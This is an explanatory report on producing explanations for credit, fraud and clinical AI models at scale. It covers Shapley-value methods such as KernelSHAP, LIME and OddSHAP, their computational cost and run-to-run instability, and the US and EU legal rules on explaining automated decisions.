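# Explaining very large models at high volume in healthcare and finance

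## Models, explanations and the people who need them

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine learning that studies how to give people the reasons behind a model's output. A bank's model may put a borrower's risk of default at 60%, or a hospital's model may mark a scan as urgent, but the output doesn't show why. An explanation gives the reasons as a list of numbers, a highlighted picture or a few sentences. Banks, payment firms and hospitals often need one for each decision, and the busiest of them make millions of decisions a day, some within a fraction of a second. Explanations are hard to produce at that rate because the more careful methods may run a model thousands of times to explain a single output.

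The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority and answered by 118 firms, found that 81% of the firms using AI already used some method of explanation. 64% used one based on Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the data behind it. Even so, 46% of the firms using or planning to use AI said they only partly understood the technology.

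### Three kinds of model

A table of loan applications has a row for each applicant and a column for each input variable, which is an item of data the model receives, such as income. In a table of patients, one might be blood pressure. The usual model for such tables is a tree ensemble. A decision tree puts a row through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether debt is above 40% of income, and ends at a number. An ensemble combines hundreds of trees. In gradient boosting, the most popular version, each new tree corrects errors that the earlier ones left. Gradient boosting made up 32% of the AI uses that firms reported to the Bank of England in 2024, more than three times the share of any other type. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit-risk models, links the success of trees to the way they split data at thresholds, which suits variables such as grade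 bands and debt ratios.

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) had professional fraud analysts review real transactions that a model such as LightGBM, a gradient-boosting program, had already scored. The analysts looked at each score and the reasons for it, then marked the transaction as risk or no risk. The team used the same kind of model on tables of credit applicants and of maternal health risk.

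Radiology and pathology departments work with images, and their newer systems are foundation models, large models that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. Hall (2026), in *FDA Clears CT-Based AI Triage Platform from Aidoc*, reported that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared one for CT scans. It checks an abdominal scan for 14 conditions, including aortic dissection and appendicitis according to Aidoc's list, to help decide whether to read that scan ahead of others. Emergency departments otherwise tend to read scans in order of arrival. According to company figures in AuntMinnie's *Aidoc secures new FDA clearance for CT triage system*, across the 11 newly cleared conditions the system on average caught 97% of true cases and correctly left 98% of scans without the condition unflagged.

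The model in *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* uses an image of a lung tumour slide to estimate whether the tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene, which affects the choice of drug. Its mean AUC on slides from outside institutions was 0.861, meaning a random slide with the mutation scored higher than a random slide without it about 86% of the time.

Language models take in text such as clinicians' notes, company filings or written-out loan applications. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) gives a model a borrower's details and prompts it to estimate the probability that the loan will end "Fully Paid" rather than "Charged Off" (written off as a loss), and to explain the estimate briefly. Nothing in that procedure forces the explanation to match the computation behind the probability. *Multimodal Insights into Credit Risk Modelling* (2026)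 instead feeds text and climate data to deep networks that predict default, then uses Shapley values to compare how much each type of data contributed to the predictions.

Generative AI is spreading quickly in finance, but mostly for uses other than decisions of this sort. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), generative AI made up 56% of the AI systems in the British regulators' October 2026 survey. No more than 9% of firms let AI agents take actions such as initiating payments or approving customer outcomes, or planned to within the coming year.

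### Who asks for an explanation

A rejected applicant or a patient needs to know whether to correct a wrong record, appeal, or change something before trying again. The CFA Institute's *Explainable AI in Finance* (2025) matches six groups of users to the explanations they need. It gives consumers short text they can act on, such as a statement that the loan would have been approved if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher.

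When an analyst or clinician decides whether to go along with a model, much of what they know about the case is not in the database. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that people who cannot tell what a score already takes into account cannot judge how far to adjust it for what it leaves out. A fraud analyst who has just spoken to the cardholder faces this problem.

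Validators, who test a model before and after it goes live, care less about any one case and want to catch models that get the right answer for a bad reason. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, recalls a neural network for x-rays whose predictions depended on the word "portable" in the image, which identifies the type of machine and has no medical content. Regulators need traceable documents and figures that compare groups of customers to hold an institution to its legal duties.

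Applicants and analysts want an explanation of one decision, while validators and regulators mostly want to know which input variables affect a model's output across all customers, and in which direction. Averaging many explanations of single decisions gives a rough picture of the whole model, but an explanation of the whole model does not show why it made a particular decision. For example, a model that depends mainly on income overall may still have turned down one applicant because of an old unpaid bill.

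Methods also differ in the access they need. Some probe a model from outside by changing the inputs, running the model again and recording how the output changes. Anyone who can send the model a request can do this, including a bank that rents the model from a vendor. Other methods read a neural network's activations, the lists of numbers it holds at each layer while it processes an input. Researchers search the activations, often with a tool called a sparse autoencoder, for internal features, which are directions or units that respond to a recognisable concept. A tree ensemble has no such layers, but methods can use its structure instead. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) note in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* that a method designed for trees can calculate exactly what outside probing can only estimate.

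### The Shapley value, with a loan

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses "attribution" narrowly, to mean splitting one prediction into a signed number for each input variable. These numbers are called contribution scores, and the Shapley value is the standard way to calculate them.

Suppose that the average default risk among a lender's applicants is 0.20, and that a model with two inputs, income and debt, predicts a risk of 0.60 for one applicant. The predicted risk is 0.30 when only the applicant's income is known and 0.40 when only the debt is known. How much of the 0.40 rise above the average is attributed to each input depends on which is added first.

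| Order | Income's share | Debt's share |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 |
| Debt, then income | 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 | 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Neither order has the better claim, so the Shapley value averages them. Income gets 0.15 and debt gets 0.25, which together make up the whole rise of 0.40. For any number of input variables *d*, the formula is

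$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

*F* is the set of all input variables, and *S* is a coalition, a subset that the method treats as known while it treats the rest as absent. The term *v(S)* is the expected prediction given that coalition, and the square bracket is the change in that prediction when variable *i* joins. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the variables in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With two variables it is always one half, so income gets ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0.20 = 0.15.

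In 1953, Lloyd Shapley devised a rule for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that six existing explanation methods shared one additive form and proposed Shapley values as the common standard, under the name SHAP. Shapley values are attractive because they are provably the only scores that meet four conditions: the scores add up to the full change in the prediction; two variables with the same effect in every coalition get the same score; a variable that never changes the prediction gets zero; and when two models are added together, so are their scores.

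There is a price in computation. Two variables make four coalitions, but thirty make more than a billion, so most methods have to estimate.

The scores also discard information. In the loan example, income alone adds 0.10, debt alone adds 0.20, and another 0.10 appears only when the two occur together. The Shapley value splits this joint effect evenly. A different model, in which income always adds 0.15 and debt always adds 0.25, would produce the same two scores, so a reader could not tell the models apart.

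There is more than one way to treat an input as absent. A model built for two inputs cannot usually run on one, so the method fills the gap with values from background data, such as the records of past applicants, and averages the results. It can draw debts from all past applicants, or only from those whose income is similar to this applicant's. Sarpong and Commey show that the two choices agree only when the input variables are independent of each other, which income and debt seldom are. If a model ignores income, drawing from all applicants gives income a score of zero, but drawing from similar applicants can give it a sizeable score, because income carries information about debt. The right choice depends on whether the question is about the model or about the people in the data, and an explanation should include a note of which question it answers.

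Different explanation methods disagree considerably. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both ranked the input variables in the same order.

### Four qualities of an explanation

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computed. One can test it by removing input variables. In the loan example, removing debt lowers the prediction from 0.60 to 0.30 and removing income lowers it only to 0.40, which agrees with debt's larger score. Stability is how consistent an explanation remains on a rerun or after a tiny change to the input. For example, an applicant should not receive a new set of reasons for owing one pound more.

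An explanation is clear if the person who receives it understands it. Making it useful for a decision is harder, because people must decide more accurately or more quickly with it than without it.

An explanation can easily have some of these qualities without the others. If a lender told every rejected applicant "your income is too low", the explanation would be perfectly stable and clear, but faithful only by luck. A printout of 200 exact scores may be faithful but too much for a reader to take in. In an image-recognition example from Rudin, heat maps of the regions that mattered to a network looked essentially the same for the label "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". Such a map may correctly show which parts of an image the network used without helping a radiologist make a decision. When Oliveira e Silva and colleagues measured the four qualities separately, the calculated measures,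 including faithfulness, were poor guides to what analysts found clear or useful. Good results on a faithfulness test are therefore not evidence that an explanation helps anyone.

### Models that are interpretable by construction

Rudin proposes that we stop explaining opaque models and instead build ones that people can follow directly, such as a short list of rules, a points score or a small linear model. Lundberg and Lee agree that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) shows the difference in credit scoring. In a logistic regression, multiplying each coefficient by the applicant's value gives that variable's exact contribution to the logarithm of the odds of default, whereas the study relies on SHAP to explain XGBoost, a gradient-boosting model. An explanation that takes one multiplication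 per variable is a considerable attraction for a firm that makes millions of decisions a day.

Her argument has two parts, one of which is about faithfulness. An explanation that matched an opaque model everywhere would be that model, so any simpler account must be wrong somewhere, and if it is wrong for one case in ten, nobody can know which cases to trust. Shapley values technically avoid this objection because they always add up to the prediction, but the two loan models with identical scores show that the underlying problem remains.

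Rudin also calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables with meaningful columns. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from understanding the results and repairing the data. Her best-known case is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict re-arrest from more than 130 factors. A machine-learned list of three rules, using only age, sex and prior offences, matched its accuracy on data from Broward County, Florida. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, so this result is better evidence against secrecy than against complex machine learning. Rudin's broader observation that standard machine-learning tools predict re-arrest no better than interpretable ones is stronger evidence against the trade-off.

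Credit data support her thesis less well. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* summarizes a decade of benchmarks in which tree ensembles beat logistic regression by a margin that is "material but not overwhelming", though a large lender may well find it worth having. Her case is weaker still for images. She accepts that deep learning brought major gains there and that interpretability is much harder to define, but she argues that designers can build some of it in without losing accuracy.

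Opaque models persist for reasons besides accuracy. A vendor that charges per prediction has little to sell if its model is simple enough for customers to apply by hand. Interpretable models also take more work to build, because finding the best short rule list is a hard computational problem and many organisations lack analysts with the training. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), most practitioners never try to build an interpretable model. Many executives also seem untroubled by opacity. EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026) reports a survey of 300 bank executives in which 63% would consider a less transparent model if it performed better, though SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI software, sponsored the research.

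Rudin proposes that anyone introducing an opaque model should at least have to publish the accuracy of the best interpretable alternative. That would help a lender that builds its own models, but a growing number of important systems come from outside suppliers. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that third parties supplied 53% of the most consequential systems in 2026, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of firms claimed deep knowledge of the systems they buy, compared with 77% for those they build, and 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and contracts. A firm in that position cannot replace the model with a rule list or read its activations, so it has to probe the model from outside to get its own explanation.

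## What lenders and hospitals must explain, and how soon

A lender that buys its credit model from a vendor is still responsible for the decisions it makes with that model. The law sets how much the lender must explain, to whom, and how soon. Most of these rules don't require explanations in real time, but some are strict about accuracy.

### Refused credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American creditors to give their reasons when they refuse credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in Regulation B. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a creditor has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either include the specific reasons in the notice or tell the applicant that they may ask for them. The applicant then has 60 days to ask and the creditor has 30 days to reply,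 so the reasons can lawfully arrive up to 120 days after the creditor received the completed application.

The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. A lender cannot just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or qualifying score. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored, which amounts to a legal requirement that explanations be faithful. The lender must disclose a principal reason even if its link to creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant, as with "age of automobile".

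Otherwise the notice needs little detail. The bureau considers listing more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant. The lender also need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. A compliant notice can therefore leave the applicant unsure what to change.

The interpretation describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons, both designed for scorecards that add up points. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. The methods differ in whether that average covers all applicants or only those who barely passed.

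| Factor | Applicant | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 | 15 | 25 | 5 |
| Debt | 15 | 25 | 10 | 32 | 17 |
| Payment history | 30 | 35 | 5 | 34 | 4 |

The first comparison makes income the main reason and the second makes it debt, and the lender may use either.

These shortfalls are Shapley values with the sign reversed. On a scorecard the total is a plain sum, so when factor *i* joins a coalition, the applicant's own points replace the average points for that factor, whatever else is already known. Every order of adding the factors gives the same change:

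$$\phi_i = s_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[s_i(X_i)]$$

Here *s<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>)* is the number of points the applicant gets on factor *i*, and the second term is the average over the background data. The two official methods differ only in whose records they use as background data. A tree ensemble has no separate points for income, because the effect of income can depend on debt. The bureau accepts other methods if their results are "substantially similar" to those of the first two, but it doesn't say how to test similarity for a model without points.

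When a lender decides in stages, as many do, the reasons for a refusal must come from the stage the applicant failed. They must be factors in the scoring model if the application failed there, or factors the loan officer reviewed if it passed the model and the officer refused it. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose up to four key factors behind the score, or five in some cases. A lender cannot satisfy Regulation B simply by passing on the factors that came with a score it bought.

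The CFPB applied these rules to AI in two circulars. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the position that a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. In the second, the CFPB (2023) told lenders not to tick the nearest reason on a sample form if that reason is inaccurate. According to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, the bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025. That removed its published reading of how the rule applies to AI, but the accuracy requirement is in the official interpretation, which remains in place. In November 2025 the bureau proposed amendments to Regulation B on discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes, but none to the notice requirements.

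Under Regulation B, a payment firm that blocks a suspicious card purchase in a fraction of a second usually does not have to give the cardholder a statement of reasons. The rule's definition of adverse action excludes a refusal to authorise a transaction at the point of sale, unless the refusal amounts to closing that customer's account, worsening its terms or denying a request for more credit.

### What American bank supervisors expect

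Supervisors want to know whether a bank understands its models. On 17 April 2026, three federal agencies replaced their main guidance on model risk, a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7, with SR 26-2. The attachment to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) covers explainability under "conceptual soundness", the part of validation that examines a model's design and assumptions. According to the attachment, using interpretability measures or comparing a model with others may be more practical for some models than evaluating the theory behind them. It does not specify a method or set a standard of faithfulness.

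Validation generally comes before a model's first use, and monitoring continues afterwards. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validating it if it adds controls, such as limits on the model's use. These steps do not include explaining each decision. The principles also apply to vendors' models, although the agencies accept that a bank may never see the code or the training data.

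The guidance has little legal force. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the agency that supervises national banks, says a request for information on banks' use of such systems will follow. It also rescinds the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models.

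A bank that uses a language model to judge loan applications is therefore probably not covered by the guidance but still subject to Regulation B. It must give accurate principal reasons for each refusal, and some researchers argue that current methods cannot extract those reasons from a language model.

### Two European rights to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where the law permits such a decision, the person may demand human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to meaningful information about the logic involved. It was long disputed whether these provisions amounted to a right to an explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the phrase "an explanation of the decision reached"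 appears only in a recital, which is not legally binding. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) describes a split between scholars who saw a full right to explanation and others who saw a very limited right to be informed.

A dispute over a phone contract settled much of what must be explained. A mobile operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had not told her enough about the logic of the check. She asked a second court to enforce the decision, and that court asked the EU's Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet had to do in practice.

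The CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025) requires a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. A formula or an algorithm is not enough by itself, but the Court suggested that it might suffice to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the outcome. That is closer to the CFA Institute's example, telling an applicant that $5,000 more income would have secured the loan, than to a list of contribution scores. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* notes that a company need not disclose the algorithm, and that a court can examine trade secrets in private.

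The GDPR gives a company one month to answer such a request, and two more if the request is complex. According to *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026), a proposal to amend the GDPR was still before the European Parliament in August 2026.

The second right, in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, lets a person ask the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need only be based on the system's output, so the article still applies when a loan officer relies on a score. Article 86 sets no deadline. It does not apply where other EU law already provides the right, so AlgoSoc argues that it matters only where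 the GDPR gives no right to an explanation. That would make it useful mainly for decisions that people make with a model's help.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, such as medical devices. The delay covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, so it does not affect Article 86, which is in Chapter IX and has applied since 2 August 2026.

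It is doubtful that anyone can enforce Article 86 yet. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the rules that classify a system as high-risk among the delayed sections. This obstacle is arguable, because Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which already exists. The amended Article 111(2) is a stronger obstacle. It exempts operators, including deployers, from the Act for any high-risk system already on the market when the delayed rules begin, unless the system's design changes significantly after that. This covers every credit model now in use. On that wording, a refused borrower would struggle to enforce Article 86 before December 2027, and a lender could stay exempt for years by not significantly changing its model's design.

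Fraud detection is outside Article 86. Annex III, in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists systems that judge a person's creditworthiness but exempts those used to detect financial fraud. Mondaq's *High Risk AI in Financial Services*, which discusses the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, reports that the exemption applies when fraud detection is the system's main purpose. Most anti-money-laundering systems also fall outside the list, unless they are also used for credit scoring. Life and health insurance pricing has no such exemption, so adding a fraud check to a pricing model does not exempt it.

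### Clinical software

American law gives patients no equivalent of the refusal notice, but it regulates medical software partly according to whether clinicians can check its advice. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals has been exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that the professional can independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it. Another is that the software does not analyse medical images or signals. The CT triage system and the pathology model described earlier analyse medical images, so they count as devices however well their outputs are explained.

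In September 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on what clinicians should be able to review in software that can qualify for exemption from device regulation. This includes a plain-language account of the algorithm's logic, the data behind it, the results of validation studies, and anything missing or unusual in the patient's own data. The guidance treated software for time-critical decisions as a device, partly because urgency makes people more likely to follow a machine's output without checking it (automation bias). In January 2026, the FDA revised the guidance to be more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

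The US health department's 2024 rule on health IT, known as HTI-1, required suppliers of certified electronic records to let users see 31 items of information about a predictive tool, including its intended use, its training data and the results of tests for validity and fairness. These items describe the tool as a whole rather than its output for one patient. In December 2025 the department proposed dropping these requirements.

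In Europe, Article 86 does not apply to a medical device that is high-risk only because of Annex I. Some hospital systems also fall under Annex III, including those for triaging emergency patients and those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare. For example, the European Commission classes a system that assesses whether a person qualifies for preventive screening as high-risk. A system that only identifies people who may need care is not high-risk, provided nobody uses its output to prioritise or exclude them.

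The postponed duties will matter more to clinicians. FEDIL's *AI Act update* lists human oversight among the duties that take effect in December 2027 for Annex III systems, and the same requirement will apply to medical devices from August 2028. Under Article 14 of the Act, the person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output correctly and to disregard it. That person needs the means to do both while using the system.

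### Legal deadlines and operational ones

| Rule | Who explains to whom | What | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Creditor to refused applicant | Specific principal reasons | 30 days, or up to 120 if the applicant has to ask |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Controller of the data to the person | Procedure and principles actually applied | One month from the request, extendable to three |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to affected person | System's role and main elements of the decision | On request, no fixed limit |
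| SR 26-2 | Model developers to the bank's validators | Evidence that the design is sound | Generally before first use |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider to the deployer's staff | Means to interpret the output | During use, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US device exemption | Software maker to clinician | Basis of the recommendation | When the clinician decides |

None of these rules sets a limit in seconds, so in finance the demand for instant explanations comes mainly from operations. An online lender may want to show its reasons on the same screen as the refusal, and a fraud analyst needs an explanation while the cardholder is still on the phone. Medicine is a partial exception, because clinicians must be able to review the reasons, which are of little use after the treatment. Even there, the law requires only that the explanation be ready when the clinician looks at it.

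In daily operations, too, people often need an explanation later than the decision itself. A payment firm has to approve or block a purchase while the customer stands at the till, but the program that does so needs only the score. An analyst needs the reasons on opening the case, which may be minutes or hours later. Likewise, a triage model has to move an urgent scan up the queue at once, but the radiologist needs to see what it found only on opening the scan. The latency that matters for an explanation is therefore often the time from a person's request to the answer, rather than the time from the model's decision.

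A lender that refuses a million applications a month must produce an explanation every 2.6 seconds on average, even if it has 30 days to send each one. It needs enough throughput, the number of requests a system handles per second, to keep up, but it can spread the work over nights and weekends. It must also keep each applicant's data and the exact version of the model used, because an explanation computed three weeks later from an updated model might not describe the factors that led to the refusal.

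## Estimating each input's contribution by sampling

A lender can estimate Shapley values for a vendor's model by sending in data and getting back scores, without seeing inside the model. This works for any model, from a small tree ensemble to a large network, but explaining one decision may take hundreds of thousands of model runs.

### Why exact scores are out of reach

The Shapley formula covers every coalition of variables. Each variable is either known or absent, so *d* variables have 2<sup>*d*</sup> coalitions, and every extra variable doubles the work. Ten variables have 1,024 coalitions, which is manageable. Sixty-four variables, the number in one public dataset on bankruptcy, have about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>. A computer that evaluated a billion coalitions a second would need almost 600 years to cover them all.

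Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that, for many common models, even a cleverer algorithm is unlikely to avoid going through them all. When the input variables are independent, computing the exact scores is as hard as computing the model's average prediction. Half of the proof follows from the fact that the scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. A fast way to compute the scores would therefore also give the average quickly, by subtraction, so the scores must be hard to compute whenever the average is.

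For a linear regression, the average is easy to compute by putting each variable's average into the formula. This doesn't work for a logistic regression, which passes its total through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. Computing its exact scores is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logical puzzle, a problem with no known fast algorithm. Computing exact scores is also #P-hard for neural networks built from such curves. Credit scorers can still explain a logistic regression with one multiplication per variable because they divide up the logarithm of the odds instead of the probability.

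If the method accounts for dependence between variables, exact scores are intractable even for trivial classifiers. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) shows that the difficulty depends on the type of model, the distribution of the data and how the method defines absence. Exact scores are feasible for decision trees, an important exception, but an institution has to use estimates for most other models.

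### KernelSHAP step by step

The best-known estimator is KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper as SHAP. It has four steps.

1. Draw a coalition at random, such as income and payment history out of twenty variables.
2. Keep the applicant's own values for those two and fill in the other eighteen from a background record. Do the same with each of, say, 100 background records.
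3. Run the model on the 100 filled-in records and average the predictions. The average is the estimate of *v(S)*, the value of the coalition.
4. After many coalitions, fit a weighted linear regression that predicts each coalition's value from its members. The coefficients are the contribution scores.

The regression chooses the scores that minimise

$$\sum_{S} \pi(S)\Bigl[v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Bigr]^2, \qquad \pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

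With ten variables, a coalition of one has a weight of 0.1 and a coalition of five has a weight of about 0.0014. Very small and very large coalitions get the most weight because they come closest to isolating a single variable, either on its own or as the last one missing. The formula gives the empty and full coalitions infinite weight, so the program instead requires the scores to add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

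In the earlier loan example, the average risk was 0.20. It was 0.30 with only income known, 0.40 with only debt known and 0.60 with both. The one-variable coalitions give scores of 0.10 for income and 0.20 for debt, which total 0.30, but the scores must add up to 0.40. Because the two coalitions have equal weight, the least-squares solution divides the missing 0.10 equally and gives 0.15 and 0.25, which are the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee showed that, with these weights, the solution always equals the Shapley values if the regression covers every coalition. With a sample of coalitions, the regression estimates them. Each model run helps to estimate all the scores, so KernelSHAP needs fewer runs than methods that sample separately for each variable.

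### What one explanation costs

Nearly all the computing time goes to running the model. With 2,000 coalitions and 100 background records, one explanation takes 200,000 runs. In the table, we assume that a small tree ensemble scores a million records a second in large batches and that a large network takes a tenth of a second per record.

| Model | One run | One case | A million cases |
|---|---|---|---|
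| Small tree ensemble | 1 microsecond | 0.2 seconds | 2.3 days |
| Large network | 0.1 seconds | 5.6 hours | 634 years |

Parallel hardware shortens the wait but costs money. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained 9,000 cases from a consumer-credit dataset, using 1,024 coalitions and 100 background records for each case. This took about 24 hours on one Nvidia L40S graphics processor, or 9.6 seconds a case. At that speed, a lender that refuses a million applications a month would need four such processors to explain every refusal, which is affordable. A payment firm explaining 1,000 transactions a second would need 9,600 processors.

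Computing time rises in proportion to the number of cases, the number of background records and the time the model takes per run. The effect of extra variables depends on how many coalitions the firm chooses to sample. In one comparison, Fumagalli and colleagues allowed about 100 coalitions per variable, so a model with 14 variables got 1,440 and one with 101 got 11,126.

A firm could cut the computation a hundredfold by filling in absent inputs from one fixed record instead of 100, but Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that the scores then depend heavily on which record it chooses.

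### Why a rerun can change the reasons

KernelSHAP usually draws both its coalitions and its background records at random, so a second run on the same applicant gives slightly different scores. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, explain that the typical error of such estimates shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many model runs.

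Even a small error can change the order of two close scores. Suppose debt truly contributes 0.12 and income 0.11, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The estimates will be in the wrong order 24% of the time, and two runs will disagree about the order 36% of the time. Taking four times as many samples would reduce the chance of a wrong order to 8%, and sixteen times as many would reduce it to 0.2%. If these are the fourth and fifth largest scores and a refusal notice lists four reasons, sampling error may determine whether the notice lists debt or income.

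Hwang and colleagues give a more extreme example from German credit data. A neural network refused an applicant with high confidence, and the first run of the explainer listed the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three reasons. A second run on the same model and applicant replaced all three with savings, checking account status and credit history.

Sampling more coalitions would not have helped with the same study's consumer-credit dataset, which has ten variables and therefore only 1,024 possible coalitions. Any disagreement there between explanations of the same model must come from the choice of 100 background records. Each set of records defines a slightly different average applicant to compare with, so the exact Shapley values for the same model and applicant differ from set to set.

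Lenders can make the reasons repeatable without making them more accurate. Fixing the random seed returns the same list every time, but that list is still only one of many that sampling could have produced. Lenders can also use K-means clustering to condense the background data into a few typical records. Hwang and colleagues found that this reduced the variation between runs, but the resulting explanations could differ sharply from those based on the full training data.

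Goldwasser and Hooker keep sampling until a statistical test confirms the top reasons. A lender might want at least a 90% probability of getting the right set of four. The test has to be designed for repeated checking, since stopping the first time an ordinary test succeeds would produce too many false confirmations. This method uses model runs efficiently because clear cases finish early. But the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between two scores, so a near-tie can take very long and an exact tie would never finish. A live service would need a cap on the number of runs and a rule for ties.

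### LIME

LIME, an older method introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), also fits a linear formula to the results of many model runs. It runs the model on random variations of a case and weights each one by exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *D* is the distance from the original and *σ* is a width that the user sets, so closer variations count more. The formula typically keeps only a handful of variables, and their coefficients serve as the explanation.

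This weighting is a rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee showed that it does not in general produce Shapley values, so the scores may not add up to the prediction. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that the choice of *σ* can also lead to conflicting results between runs.

LIME, like KernelSHAP, is slow because it has to run the model many times for each explanation. On a 2016 laptop, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds, using 5,000 variations of the input, but explaining a prediction from an image-recognition network took about ten minutes. *BayLIME* (2020) points out that the only effective way to speed LIME up is to run the model less often, which makes the explanations less consistent.

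Explanations estimated by sampling are not very consistent. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast-cancer dataset, using 1,000 variations each time and asking for the top five variables. Only three variables appeared consistently, and even their order changed. This is partly because a small change in the sample can change which variables LIME selects.

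### More accuracy from each model run

When every model run is expensive, a better estimator is worth more than a faster computer. Fumagalli and colleagues built theirs, OddSHAP, on the discovery that part of what the model runs reveal has no effect on the scores. Let *S<sup>c</sup>* be the complement of a coalition *S*, meaning all the variables that *S* leaves out. The value function then splits into two parts:

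$$v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \frac{v(S) - v(S^c)}{2}, \qquad v_{\text{even}}(S) = \frac{v(S) + v(S^c)}{2}$$

The even part is the same for a coalition and its complement, and it always cancels out of the Shapley values. In the loan example, it is 0.40 for the empty and full coalitions and 0.35 for income alone or debt alone. Income lowers the even part by 0.05 when added first and raises it by 0.05 when added second, so its average effect on the even part is zero.

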